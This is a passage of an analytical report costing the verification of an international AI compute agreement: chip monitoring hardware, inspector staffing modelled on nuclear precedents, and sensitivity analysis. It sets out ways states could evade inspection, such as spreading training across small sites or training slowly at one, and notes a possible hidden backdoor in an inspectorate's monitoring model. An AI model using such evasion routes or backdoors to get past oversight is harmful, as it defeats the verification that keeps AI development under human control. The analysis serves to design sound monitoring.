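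Equipping every chip in the world would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, at 1 to 2 percent of the chips' value. This assumes 20 million H100-equivalents at $25,000 each, or $500 billion in total (own arithmetic). That total may be too high, since newer chips offer more computing power per dollar, but it also excludes buildings and power supplies, which operators would have to expand if each chip did less work. If equipping the chips also kept each one idle for a day, operators could lose another $1.3 billion in income, at the rate calculated earlier for stopping all AI data centers.

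Equipment on the cables would cost less because its cost depends on the number of sites and connections, not chips. At an assumed $1 million per site, fitting 1,000 data centers would cost $1 billion. The passive splitters are inexpensive, so most of the money would go to the gateways, installation and testing.

The trusted cluster would be the smallest of the three expenses. The 140 chips needed for a limit of 10²⁵ operations would fill two racks and cost a little over $6 million. The 1,400 chips needed for a limit of 10²⁴ would fill about 20 racks and cost $60 million or more (own arithmetic). Security would add a lot to the cost, because the cluster would handle the most valuable secrets of several companies and governments.

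The closest published design for such a building is in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*. The reported prices, $37 million to $50 million for a pilot and $277 million to $345 million at enterprise scale, are unconfirmed and are for a building with a different purpose. RAND's centers would run finished AI models for uses such as national security and emergency response, with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. A trusted cluster would have to repeat many companies' jobs, including training, so its software could not stay fixed. It would also have to convince two rival governments that neither could steal anything from it, which a center with one owner doesn't need to do.

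The RAND figures are still a useful rough guide. If the clusters lasted five years, a $50 million one would cost $10 million a year and a $345 million one would cost $69 million a year (own arithmetic), before staff and electricity. Each side might insist on a cluster in its own territory, which would double the cost. Even then, the inspectorate would pay less per year than the IAEA spends on verification.

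### What a slowdown would cost

Monitoring equipment can slow a chip down, and that cost recurs every year on every chip. Encryption is a good example. A monitoring processor can control which chips work together if it encrypts the data that passes between them, so that only approved chips can read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate the burden on an H100 as

overhead = B × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

B is the number of bytes that pass through the connection each second. Encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 simple operations, and an H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second.

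A monitor that covers more of a chip's work takes up more of the chip's capacity, because it has more data to encrypt. Encrypting the connection that leads towards the wider network, which carries up to 128 billion bytes a second, would take about 0.5 percent of capacity. The links between neighbouring chips carry 900 billion bytes a second, which brings the burden to about 3 percent. Encrypting everything that passes between the chip and its own memory, about 3 trillion bytes a second, would take about 11 percent.

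These are order-of-magnitude estimates for a chip that encrypts data with its ordinary circuits. Special encryption circuits, which modern network cards already contain, could nearly eliminate the slowdown, but they take up space and use power. Where full encryption is too slow, the processor could check a random selection of the data with a small fraction of the computation.

If owners replace the $500 billion worth of chips every five years, the chips cost $100 billion a year, and each 1% of lost performance wastes $1 billion a year. All the dollar figures in the table are this report's own calculations.

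| Loss of performance or added cost | Where the percentage comes from | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Encrypting the connection towards the wider network | $0.5 billion |
| 1% | Low end of what developers might ordinarily tolerate | $1 billion |
| 3% | Encrypting the links between neighbouring chips | $3 billion |
| 5% | Tolerable if regulations required it | $5 billion |
| 11% | Encrypting the chip's memory traffic | $11 billion |
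| 20% | Tolerable with high-level support | $20 billion |

A 1 percent slowdown would cost as much in 11 days as IFP's three-year program. Over a year, it would cost about five times what the IAEA's regular budget provides for verification (own arithmetic). The cost of the slowdown also grows with the number of chips, while the development cost stays the same.

Lost income could be higher than the wasted spending on chips. Using the income modeled by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 1 percent loss would be about $24 million a year at one new 100-megawatt data center and at most about $4.8 billion (own arithmetic) across all AI data centers. Either way, most of the loss would be a compliance cost.

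This makes research into faster monitoring a good investment. Reducing the slowdown from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would save $100 million a year (own arithmetic), as much as the top of Petrie and Aarne's cost range for the whole development effort. A government that cut development spending could easily cost its own industry much more than it saved.

### Limits on communication between chips

Scher and Thiergart consider a cap on how fast chips exchange data especially promising, partly because it needs no new processor and no access to code. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. When many groups train one model together, they must exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it. Groups that answer users' questions in text only need to send and receive words. The slow connections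 would therefore block large training runs but barely affect text services.

Operators could set up the limits with existing network equipment, and inspectors could check them with visits and cameras. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in less than a year. They warn that the limits could rule out image generation. The same applies to video, because both involve far more data than text. They also say that better methods of training over slow connections could defeat the limits. Inspectors would then have to tighten the limits, which would hamper more permitted uses.

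The direct cost of this method would be low, since it mostly requires switches, cameras and inspectors, but its compliance cost could easily be higher than that of a processor beside each chip. If 5 percent of the world's AI chips were producing images and video and had to stop, the idle chips would cost $5 billion a year (own arithmetic, with an assumed share). Operators could move that work to a few sites with stricter inspections and keep the limits everywhere else. The method would also be unsuitable for any site where a developer was doing a large training run that the agreement allowed.

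### Fitting old chips or waiting for new ones

Designers could build a monitoring processor into new AI chips, which would make it harder to remove and let it monitor more of the chip's work. Its cost would be part of the cost of manufacturing the chip. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all leading designs would take one to four years, and that the previous generation would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

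Equipment for existing chips could be ready sooner. Petrie and Aarne think it could be in use within two to four years if it proves easy to integrate. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop the equipment and another year to manufacture and fit it. Longview Philanthropy prioritized this approach and changes to the chips' existing firmware, the built-in software that controls them, because it wanted mechanisms that could be in use within one to five years.

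The wait for new chips could be longer than estimated. In the estimate, the wait ends when old chips are no longer useful for the most advanced models, but an agreement with a low limit would still have to monitor those chips. The estimate also assumes that companies keep buying chips at the recent rate. An agreement that limited AI compute would probably reduce those purchases, so old chips would stay in use longer.

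Replacing old chips early would be the most expensive option. Owners who scrapped the $500 billion fleet halfway through its life would write off about $250 billion, whereas adding monitoring hardware to the same chips, at 1 to 2 percent of their value, would cost $5 billion to $10 billion (own arithmetic). Waiting for owners to replace the chips on their normal schedule would avoid both costs, but until then the inspectorate would have to rely on visits and re-running.

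To add monitoring hardware to existing chips, the inspectorate first has to find them. Equipment added later is also easier to separate from the chip, and its casing has to fit many different servers and cooling systems. One option is to replace the network card, which some operators already choose for themselves. Petrie and Aarne consider it the most promising place for outside developers to start. However, the largest cloud companies have designed their own network hardware and procedures, which would be costly to replace.

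Combining these methods would probably be cheapest. An agreement could start with recorders on the cables and a trusted cluster, add casings only at the sites that hold the most chips, and require built-in monitoring in all new designs. The casings would then be needed for only a few years, and perhaps for only a fraction of the chips. If they covered a tenth of the $500 billion worth of chips, at 1 to 2 percent of the chips' value, they would cost $500 million to $1 billion (own arithmetic).

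None of these designs has yet been shown to withstand tampering by a government. Longview Philanthropy expects them to work best against states that want to cheat without getting caught, and thinks nobody could prevent tampering by a state willing to break the rules openly. It suggests backing the devices up with inspections, cameras and rules against moving chips or taking them offline. Paying for the devices but cutting the inspectors would therefore be a considerable risk, at least until independent experts had tried hard to defeat the devices and failed.

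## The staff of an inspectorate

The number of inspectors needed depends on how many sites they visit, how often they go and how long they stay. Planners have to guess all three before a treaty exists. American researchers did this for a nuclear treaty in the 1990s, and their study shows how easily such an estimate can be too low.

### From visits to a payroll

The calculation has two steps.

person-days of inspection = sites × visits a year × inspectors per visit × days per visit

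staff = (person-days of inspection + days spent on travel, analysis and management) / working days a year

An inspectorate that sent four people to each of 100 data centers four times a year, for ten days each time, would need 16,000 person-days of inspection. An employee works about 220 days a year after weekends, holidays and leave, so the visits would take about 73 staff. At $240,000 each, the Congressional Budget Office's figure for a US export-control employee, they would cost about $17 million a year. These totals are this report's own arithmetic, and every input is an assumption.

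But those 73 people would spend every working day inside a data center, with no time to travel or write reports. The visits involve 1,600 individual trips, and two days of travel for each would add 3,200 days to the 16,000 on site. One day of preparation and reporting for each day on site would add another 16,000. The total of 35,200 days would require 160 staff at a cost of $38 million (own arithmetic). Each would spend about 100 days a year on site.

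Each visit in this example also takes 40 inspector-days on site, while the IAEA's average field activity takes four or five, including travel. Visits of the IAEA's average size would need only about a tenth of the staff, but four people could hardly search a large data center and examine a sample of its chips in a day.

### A nuclear precedent

In September 1993 President Clinton proposed a ban on making highly enriched uranium and plutonium for bombs, usually called the Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty. States have never concluded it. *Routine Inspection Effort Required for Verification of a Nuclear Material Production Cutoff* (Dougherty, Fainberg and colleagues, 1996) estimated how much inspection work verifying the ban would take. The study was done at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and used a database of about 875 nuclear facilities in the five recognised nuclear-weapon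 states and in India, Israel and Pakistan.

For each type of facility, they added up a year's work:

annual effort = yearly inventory + (number of interim checks × days for each) + (number of flow checks × days for each)

A plant that enriches uranium in centrifuges needs 79 person-days of inspection. The inventory takes 25, five interim checks take two each, and eleven flow checks, which measure the material entering and leaving the plant, take four each. An ordinary power reactor needs nine person-days. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, needs 935, mostly because an inspector has to be there on every shift for 200 days a year.

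The study applied these numbers to three possible versions of the treaty.

| What inspectors would routinely check | Person-days a year | Extra inspectors | Yearly cost, 1990s dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian nuclear activity, and military reactors that should be shut down | 35,000 | 850 | $280 million |
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants, and sites that store or process what they produce | 29,000 | 710 | $230 million |
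| Mainly production at those plants and where the material goes, with lighter checks | 10,000 | 240 | $80 million |

IAEA safeguards used 8,200 person-days in 1993, so even the lightest version would have more than doubled the work.

Dougherty and colleagues noted that about 200 IAEA inspectors had carried out the 8,200 person-days, or 41 each (own arithmetic), and assumed that new inspectors would manage the same, rather than dividing the total by 220. The rate seems to have changed little since. In 2021, the IAEA's 280 inspectors spent about 13,000 days in the field, excluding quarantine, or 46 each (own arithmetic) even with travel and rest days included.

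If each inspector did 41 days of inspection a year, the 100 data centers would need 390 inspectors and $94 million a year, more than five times the simple estimate (own arithmetic). That is probably too high, because inspectors would lose less time to travel on ten-day visits than IAEA inspectors do on short checks at reactors. A number between 160 and 390 inspectors seems much more realistic than 73.

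An inspectorate also has costs beyond salaries. The IAEA's safeguards department spent $65 million in 1993, or about $8,000 per person-day, which covered equipment and analysis as well as staff. If prices have risen by a factor of 2.25 since then, that is $18,000 per person-day today, and 16,000 person-days would cost about $290 million (own arithmetic). An AI inspectorate might need less equipment than the IAEA.

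Estimates made before a treaty exists are also imprecise. An earlier Brookhaven study had estimated 666 facilities and 29,000 person-days for the broadest version. About a year later, a better database raised those figures to 875 facilities and 35,000 person-days. The IAEA estimated that a similarly strict version would take 25,400 person-days and cost $140 million, half the cost Brookhaven had estimated. Both groups could draw on decades of experience inspecting such plants, which nobody has with AI data centers.

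Challenge inspections need larger teams. Dougherty and colleagues assumed ten inspectors for 12 days, at just under $1 million per inspection, and perhaps twenty inspectors if they had to seal the site around the clock. The search budget in the section on tracking chips allowed $3 million for 50 challenge inspections, based on the cost of an average IAEA visit. Fifty 12-day inspections by ten-person teams would take 6,000 person-days and cost more than $100 million at today's prices (own arithmetic), which is more than the rest of the search budget.

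The study's biggest saving came from relying on other inspectors. The IAEA had found it could halve its effort in countries where Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, was already inspecting. Dougherty and colleagues suggested that the United States and Russia might inspect each other in the same way, with the IAEA as auditor. The United States and China could do this for AI, but most of the cost would move from the inspectorate's budget to their own. Smaller countries would also have to trust the two powers to report each other's violations.

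### What one employee costs

The $240,000 covers pay and benefits, but not offices, computers or contracts. There is a fuller estimate for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's center for testing AI models. CAISI has about $15 million a year, and Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis think it needs at least $84 million (IFP 2026).

IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and the cost of running the organization, which gives about $350,000 per employee. It then adds 10 percent for other overhead, and on top of that 10 percent for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing. IFP's later report on automated AI research gives the proposed staff as 184. At $350,000 each, 184 people cost $64 million, and the additions bring the total to $84 million (own arithmetic).

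The budget per head is therefore about $457,000, nearly twice the Congressional Budget Office's figure (own arithmetic). Excluding any trusted cluster, an inspectorate would probably spend less on computing than CAISI but much more on travel. IFP also uses the same salary for everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior engineers.

IFP regards $84 million as a minimum. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing AI as Britain spends on its AI Security Institute, it would spend $850 million a year. This figure reflects Britain's priorities more than the cost of an employee, but it suggests that governments will pay for this kind of expertise when they consider it important.

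An inspectorate would compete with AI companies for staff. IFP expects that CAISI will have to pay its senior researchers and team leaders more than the normal federal ceiling, which special pay rules allow. The most sought-after group is tiny. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of compute to develop a leading model.

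Technicians can count chips and check seals, and auditors can compare records, so an inspectorate doesn't need those 150 people. But it needs some specialists who can read training code and recognise a forbidden run disguised as something else. If 15 of the 160 inspectors were specialists who cost $1 million each, the payroll would rise from $38 million to about $50 million (own arithmetic, with an assumed cost per specialist). The inspectorate could afford that, but finding the 15 would be harder, especially since each side would want its own specialists and companies would object to an inspector who might later join a competitor.

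### Periodic visits or permanent presence

Quarterly visits of ten days leave gaps of about 81 days. At the speed assumed in earlier sections, finishing a run of 10²⁵ operations in that time would take about 2,800 H100s. Lower-precision arithmetic is about twice as fast and would cut this to about 1,400 (own calculation). Unpredictable dates would make cheating riskier, but inspectors who arrived after the run would have to rely on records the operator had not falsified.

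The alternative is to keep people at each site. Keeping two people on duty at all hours takes 17,520 hours of work a year. An employee works about 1,760 hours a year, so each site needs ten staff and 100 sites need about 1,000. Their pay and benefits would cost $240 million a year (own arithmetic).

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses a less expensive form of permanent presence, placing two resident inspectors in each commercial nuclear power plant, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes. Placing two residents at each of 100 data centers would take 200 people if they worked ordinary hours.

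The table compares these arrangements for 100 sites. The staff numbers and costs are own arithmetic on assumed inputs.

| Arrangement | Staff | At $240,000 each | At $457,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ten-day visits a year by four people, no time off site | 73 | $17 million | $33 million |
| Same visits, with travel, preparation and reports | 160 | $38 million | $73 million |
| Same visits, at 41 days on site per inspector | 390 | $94 million | $178 million |
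| Two residents per site in ordinary hours | 200 | $48 million | $91 million |
| Two people on duty at all hours | 1,000 | $240 million | $457 million |

Resident inspectors may cost no more than long quarterly visits, because they don't have to travel. They also learn what is normal at a site and can notice when something changes. But they may become too friendly with the operator's staff, so the inspectorate would have to move them every few years. It would also need cameras and sensors to cover nights and weekends.

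Round-the-clock presence makes most sense at a few sites. In the Brookhaven study, reprocessing plants were 52 of the 875 facilities but accounted for 60 to 75 percent of the effort. If two people were on duty at all hours at the ten largest data centers and the other 90 received ten-day visits, the inspectorate would need about 240 staff instead of 1,000 (own calculation, using the estimate that includes travel and reports).

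Inspectors on site can make sure that nobody opens a casing, bypasses a cable monitor or carries chips out of the building. They can also confirm that chips are switched off. Confirming what chips compute when they are on is much harder, and even constant presence would not show it.

### What draft agreements ask of inspectors

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is the oldest of the drafts and contains the least about staff. It proposes a worldwide ban on training above a set amount of compute and leaves the agency that would enforce the ban to later negotiations.

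MIRI's far more detailed draft would create a Coalition Technical Body with seven divisions, including ones for tracking chips, checking their use and research controls. The body would verify chip use continuously at every declared site, with inspectors, cameras, power measurements or other methods. If it could not tell what chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors or instruments would continually check that they stayed off.

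The most labour-intensive clause covers training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be on site for each run, check that the code uses only approved techniques, and approve the run in writing. With the faster, less precise arithmetic, sixteen H100s need about a week for 10²² operations, so 1,000 H100s need less than three hours (own arithmetic). Developers at a large data center could easily want to start several such runs a day. If developers proposed 1,000 runs a year worldwide and each took both inspectors five days to review, the reviews would take 10,000 person-days a year, more than the IAEA spent on all its safeguards inspections in 1993. If each inspector spent 100 days a year on site, this would require 100 inspectors and cost $24 million a year (own arithmetic).

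If developers needed inspectors' approval for their chips, too few inspectors would mean delays. The draft cites American meat inspection as a precedent, where producers cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site. Under a similar rule for AI, an inspectorate that saved money on staff would cost companies more than it saved, because their chips would have to wait for approval.

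Other clauses reduce the inspectors' work. The technical body could require states to move their chips into fewer facilities, and the draft suggests that each one be no more than 12 hours' travel from an international airport. Consolidation is probably the best way to save on staff, since resident inspectors cost about the same at a site with 10,000 chips as at one with 100,000.

Recruitment would be hardest at the start. States would have 120 days to list their chips and move all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, while inspectors watched. If four people spent ten days at each of 1,000 sites in that time, the inspectorate would need about 550 people at work from the first day (own arithmetic). By IFP's count, barely 50 people now work on technical AI verification. Dougherty and colleagues warned of the same problem for a nuclear inspectorate, which had an experienced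 agency to build on. The draft mentions the possible alternative of beginning with the largest data centers and working down, which would give the inspectorate time to hire and train but also give states more time to hide chips.

MIRI's draft also restricts AI research, which requires a different kind of inspector. Article IX of the version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for a halt, suggests that the International Superintelligence Agency could interview researchers and place embedded auditors in selected high-risk organizations, such as former AI laboratories. The draft estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the restricted research. Interviewing 10,000 of them once a year, with two interviewers for half a day each, would take 10,000 person-days, or about 100 staff. Placing two auditors in each of 50 organizations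 would take another 100. Together they would cost $48 million a year (own arithmetic, with assumed numbers). An agreement that limited only compute could do without them.

MIRI adds in its summary that representatives of every member state would staff the research controls division. With 100 members, that would be at least 100 more people, although their governments might pay them.

The versions also differ on who controls the money. In the November 2025 draft, only members of the Executive Council pay, which at first means the United States and China. The council adopts the budget by consensus, so either country could block it and leave the inspectorate short of staff. *Article III* in If Anyone Builds It gives control of the budget to a conference of all member states. That would make it harder for one country to block the inspectorate's funding, but members could still fail to pay, as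 the IAEA's unpaid dues show.

### Whether AI could do part of the work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't work yet. An inspectorate would therefore need the most staff at the start and could reduce their number as the technology improved.

The savings from equipment alone may be modest. Dougherty and colleagues cite an informal estimate that remote monitoring could save 8 to 20 percent of the IAEA's inspection effort. AI could save more because it could also do desk work, such as comparing chip registries with shipping records, reading operators' logs, checking code against the list of approved techniques and drafting reports. In the 160-person example, preparation and reporting take up 16,000 of the 35,200 working days. If AI halved that, the inspectorate would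 need 36 fewer people and save about $9 million a year (own arithmetic).

Much more could be saved on guarding sites at night. If AI systems watched the cameras and sensors at all hours, two residents per site could replace round-the-clock shifts. At 100 sites, this would cut the staff from 1,000 to 200 and save $192 million a year. Even if each site produced one false alarm a day and each alarm took an hour to investigate, the investigations would need only about 21 people (own arithmetic).

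The states would have to trust the software, however. IFP lists hidden backdoors in foreign AI models among the things CAISI should look for, and an inspectorate's own model could also contain one. As with the servers that time chips' signals, each side could run its own model on the same camera images and records, and inspectors could investigate whenever the results differed. Someone would still have to visit regularly to check that the cameras showed the real room.

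## How the assumptions change the total

One formula can combine the costs estimated so far:

yearly total = S × s + C × c + K + D / 5

- S is the number of declared sites, and s is the yearly cost of checking one.
- C is the number of AI chips in H100-equivalents, and c is the yearly cost per chip.
- K is the yearly cost of headquarters staff, the search for undeclared sites and the trusted cluster.
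- D is the cost of developing the equipment, spread over five years.

With plausible inputs, the total ranges from about $350 million to about $15 billion a year. All totals in this section are own arithmetic.

### Low, middle and high cases

In the low case, inspectors visit each of 200 large sites four times a year, and no chip needs a monitoring device. In the middle case, there are 1,000 sites, and a tenth of the chips have a casing and monitoring processor. In the high case, two people are on duty at all hours at each of 2,000 sites, and every chip has a device.

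| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Worked out from Epoch AI's estimate of electricity use |
| Inspection staff per site | 1.6 | 1.6 | 10 | Assumed visits and shifts |
| Cost per employee | $240,000 | $457,000 | $457,000 | Congressional Budget Office; IFP |
| Cable monitors per site, per year | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | Assumed |
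| **Cost per site, per year** | $584,000 | $931,000 | $4.8 million | Own arithmetic |
| AI chips | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million | Epoch AI |
| Tracking per chip, per year | $5 | $5 | $5 | Assumed failure rate |
| Share of chips with a device | None | A tenth | All | Assumed |
| Device and slowdown per equipped chip, per year | None | $150 | $250 | Petrie and Aarne's cost targets and slowdown estimates |
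| **Average cost per chip, per year** | $5 | $20 | $255 | Own arithmetic |
| Central costs per year | $123 million | $287 million | $506 million | CTBTO staffing; RAND's building prices; assumed search |
| Development per year | $6 million | $20 million | $100 million | IFP; Petrie and Aarne; assumed |
| **Total per year** | **$350 million** | **$1.6 billion** | **$15.2 billion** | Own arithmetic |

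The cost per site is calculated from staff numbers instead of the IAEA's average cost per visit, because that average already includes headquarters, which is counted separately here. Headquarters has 222 people in the low and middle cases, the same as the CTBTO's staff without its data division, and 444 in the high case. The data division's 103 people are in the search budget. The middle and high cases include the cost of full-sized challenge inspections and of two trusted clusters, one for each side.

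Checking sites accounts for 57 percent of the middle total and 63 percent of the high total. Development accounts for about 1 percent of each.

Some of this cost would be indirect. The slowdown would cost the chips' owners $100 million a year in the middle case and $3 billion in the high case. The agreement would have to settle who pays for the devices.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input in each row.

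| Change to the middle case | Yearly total |
|---|---|
| No change | $1.6 billion |
| Only clusters of 16,000 or more chips are covered | $0.8 billion |
| All clusters of 16 or more chips are covered, with one visit a year to each small one | $2.3–8.9 billion |
| The violation to be caught is ten times smaller, at the same sites | $1.7 billion |
| The required chance of detection is 99 percent, not 90 | $1.6 billion |
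| Each site needs 3.9 inspection staff, not 1.6 | $2.7 billion |
| Two people are on duty at every site at all hours | $5.5 billion |
| Each quarterly visit stops the whole site for a day | $6.9 billion |
| No chips need a device | $1.3 billion |
| All chips need a device | $4.3 billion |
| One chip in ten has to be switched off | $11.6 billion |
| The number of chips triples | $2.4 billion |
| The number of sites doubles | $2.6 billion |
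| Developers can spread training over many small sites | $1.7 billion |
| Development costs $1 billion, not $100 million | $1.8 billion |

### Which clusters the rule covers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, lets clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents go unmonitored and caps training at 10²⁴ operations. With the faster, less precise arithmetic, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach that cap. If the cap were ten times higher, 160 H100s would also need about two years to reach it, so clusters of that size could go unmonitored.

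No published count shows how many AI clusters there are of each size. Baker cites a ranking of high-performance data centers in which the 500th has 14 percent of the performance of the 50th and 0.16 percent of the performance of the first. The number of data centers in that ranking therefore grows roughly as fast as the size falls. If AI data centers follow the same pattern, then

number of sites with at least k chips ≈ 1.8 million / k

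The 1.8 million figure gives a total of 20 million H100-equivalents across all sites, if the largest site has 1.1 million and the smallest has 16.

| Ceiling on a training run | Cluster that would reach it in two years | Sites at least that large |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 16,000 chips | 110 |
| 10²⁶ | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| 10²⁵ | 160 | 11,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 16 | 110,000 |

A rule for clusters of thousands of chips would cover about 1,800 sites if it started at 1,000 chips and about 360 if it started at 5,000. Both numbers are within the range of 200 to 2,000 estimated from electricity use.

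The last row is probably too high. The formula puts more than a third of the world's chips in clusters of 16 to 1,000, but five companies hold 71 percent of AI compute and presumably keep most of it in large buildings. If only 5 percent of chips were in clusters of this size, with an average of 100 chips each, there would be 10,000 such clusters. So MIRI's draft would cover between 10,000 and 110,000 sites.

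Inspecting every small cluster in place would make little sense. A cluster of 16 H100s costs about $500,000 and a year of middle-case checks costs $931,000, so the inspectorate could buy the chips for less. Even one visit a year, at the IAEA's average of $66,000, would cost 13 percent of the chips' value. This supports the draft's requirement that states move their chips into fewer buildings. Visiting each small cluster once to watch the chips leave would cost $0.7 billion to $7.3 billion in total, and the yearly cost would then fall back towards the middle case.

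Better algorithms would also increase the number of sites. According to the MIRI draft, the operations needed to reach a given level of capability have fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, a regime that began with clusters of 1,600 chips would have to cover clusters of about 180 after two years to keep the same control over what AI can do. The number of sites would rise from 1,100 to about 10,000, and visiting each new site once a year would add about $600 million. A single invention could have a similar effect without warning. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2.

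This is one of MIRI's reasons for restricting research as well as compute. On the assumptions used earlier, staff to check the research rules would cost about $48 million a year, far less than inspecting thousands more sites. But that figure leaves out the value of the research the rules would prevent, which could easily be the larger cost.

### What inspectors have to catch, and how fast

In *Proving the Negative*, the War on the Rocks article that describes the imagined US–Chinese agreement, Daley (2026) argues that politicians choose how large a violation inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly, within limits set by technical evidence. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, numbers that did not come from seismologists. The treaty signed later that year did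 not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

Four more inspections a year would cost about $9 million at today's price for a ten-person challenge inspection, so money can't have been the obstacle. The Soviet Union worried about spying, and the United States worried that it might miss tests.

Greater certainty is also inexpensive in the AI model. Raising the chance of detection from 90 to 99 percent doubles the number of chips that inspectors examine, from about 4,600 to 9,200, and doubles the work that the trusted clusters repeat. Together these increases cost less than $10 million a year. If a violation takes 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, inspectors have to examine about 46,000 chips a year and each side needs a larger trusted cluster, which adds about $40 million.

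The cost rises much faster if detecting smaller violations also means monitoring smaller sites. A treaty could therefore require high certainty at little extra cost, as long as it did not also lower the minimum cluster size it covers.

Faster detection would cost more. Daley points out that catching a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model reveals the violation too late to serve as a warning. Keeping inspectors permanently at all 1,000 sites would add $3.8 billion a year to the middle case. Devices that report continuously might achieve much the same for less, if both sides trusted them.

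### Old chips, new chips and chips nobody trusts

The middle case assumes that casings on a tenth of the chips are enough. If existing chips could reliably report their own work, nobody would need the casings, and the total would fall by $300 million. If no existing chip could be trusted, every chip would need a casing, and the total would rise by $2.7 billion.

MIRI's rule that operators must switch off any chips the inspectorate cannot adequately check would cost more than either. Leaving a tenth of the world's chips idle would waste about $10 billion a year in chip value alone, and the lost income could be much higher. *Article VII* of the treaty text on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website would also let the inspectorate restrict chips' speed, numerical precision and data transfer rates, which would add to the cost of lost performance.

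The article allows sites to be treated differently depending on how likely they are to be used for AI and how sensitive they are for national security. A data center with few AI chips might then need only visits. Treating sites differently is probably the most realistic way to keep the share of chips with devices near a tenth.

Growth affects the chip term more than the site term. If the stock of chips tripled again in a year, as it did in 2025, the middle case would rise by $800 million. The number of large data centers had doubled in five years, according to an analyst quoted by Baker, and another year at that pace would add about $140 million. The $800 million is probably an overestimate because the model uses a price of $25,000 for every H100-equivalent, while newer chips provide more computing power per dollar.

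### Training spread over many small sites

Suppose a cheater divides a run of 10²⁶ operations among many small data centers and finishes it in 100 days. With the faster arithmetic, this takes about 11,600 H100s, or 73 clusters of 160 chips. The formula above gives about 11,000 sites of at least that size. Inspectors who chose sites by lottery would need to visit about 3.1 percent of them to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one site involved in the run. That is about 340 visits during the run, or 1,250 a year, at a cost of $82 million.

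If inspectors recognised only one in ten of the participating sites they visited, they would need about ten times as many visits, and the yearly cost would be about $800 million. The lottery works only for sites on the list, so the owners of 11,000 sites would have to declare them, and the inspectorate would need some way to find those who didn't.

A cheater would do better to train slowly at one site than to spread the training across several. Under a ceiling of 10²⁵, a cluster of 160 chips could exceed the limit on its own after two years. To have a 90 percent chance of catching it, inspectors would have to visit nine-tenths of the 11,000 sites within those two years, at a cost of about $330 million a year. By the end of the training, the developer's design would be two years old, which may be enough to deter cheating if algorithms keep improving.

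### How suspicious to be

Much of the gap between the low and high cases comes from different views of how hard a state would try to cheat. Harack and colleagues make four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that training can be spread over many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, that intelligence agencies and armed forces use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to govern even that work in detail. A verification design that works under all four should also work under easier conditions.

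These assumptions are meant for testing designs, not for setting a budget. A budget based on them would be large, at least if verification relied on visits. The first assumption brings clusters of 160 chips into the regime. After two years in which algorithms improve threefold each year, clusters of about 18 chips matter, and there are roughly 100,000 of them. Visiting each one once a year would cost $6.6 billion. If secret work at military sites means that every chip needs a device, that adds $2.7 billion. These bring the total to about $11 billion a year, almost seven times the middle case.

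Arms-control specialists tend to distrust worst-case thinking. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) make avoiding it the first lesson that AI researchers should learn from nuclear verification. Governments can never wholly exclude the worst case when a technology is dangerous enough, and the fear of a Soviet first strike never left American planning. But uncertainty about an adversary can lead to costly choices. Panda and McKeon add that politics has been a greater obstacle to nuclear verification than technology. Governments might therefore refuse to sign an agreement designed to satisfy every suspicion.

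Daley describes how this happened with the test ban. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of the treaty chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the method and the consequences of being caught. Daley expects the same contest over compute limits, with some objections exposing real defects and others intended to kill the agreement.

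Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that almost any cost seems tolerable when weighed against human extinction, although the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. The cost model's pessimistic budget is $9.3 billion a year higher than its middle case. If a successful violation would do $1 trillion of damage, the extra spending is worthwhile only if it cuts the yearly chance of one by nearly a full percentage point. If the damage equals a year of world output, a cut of one in 12,000 is enough, but nobody can estimate the chance of a secret training run that precisely.

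There are still serious reasons for suspicion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expects that, if states only volunteered chips for monitoring, the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some. It also argues that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so a small fraction of a huge stock could be dangerous. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while under inspection, as Baker recounts, and governments considerably strengthened the IAEA's powers afterwards. *If you can't trust then verify* concludes that the less two sides trust each other, the more verification they need. The American inspectors who lived beside a Soviet missile factory x-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, but a banned number of chips can fit in quite a small box.

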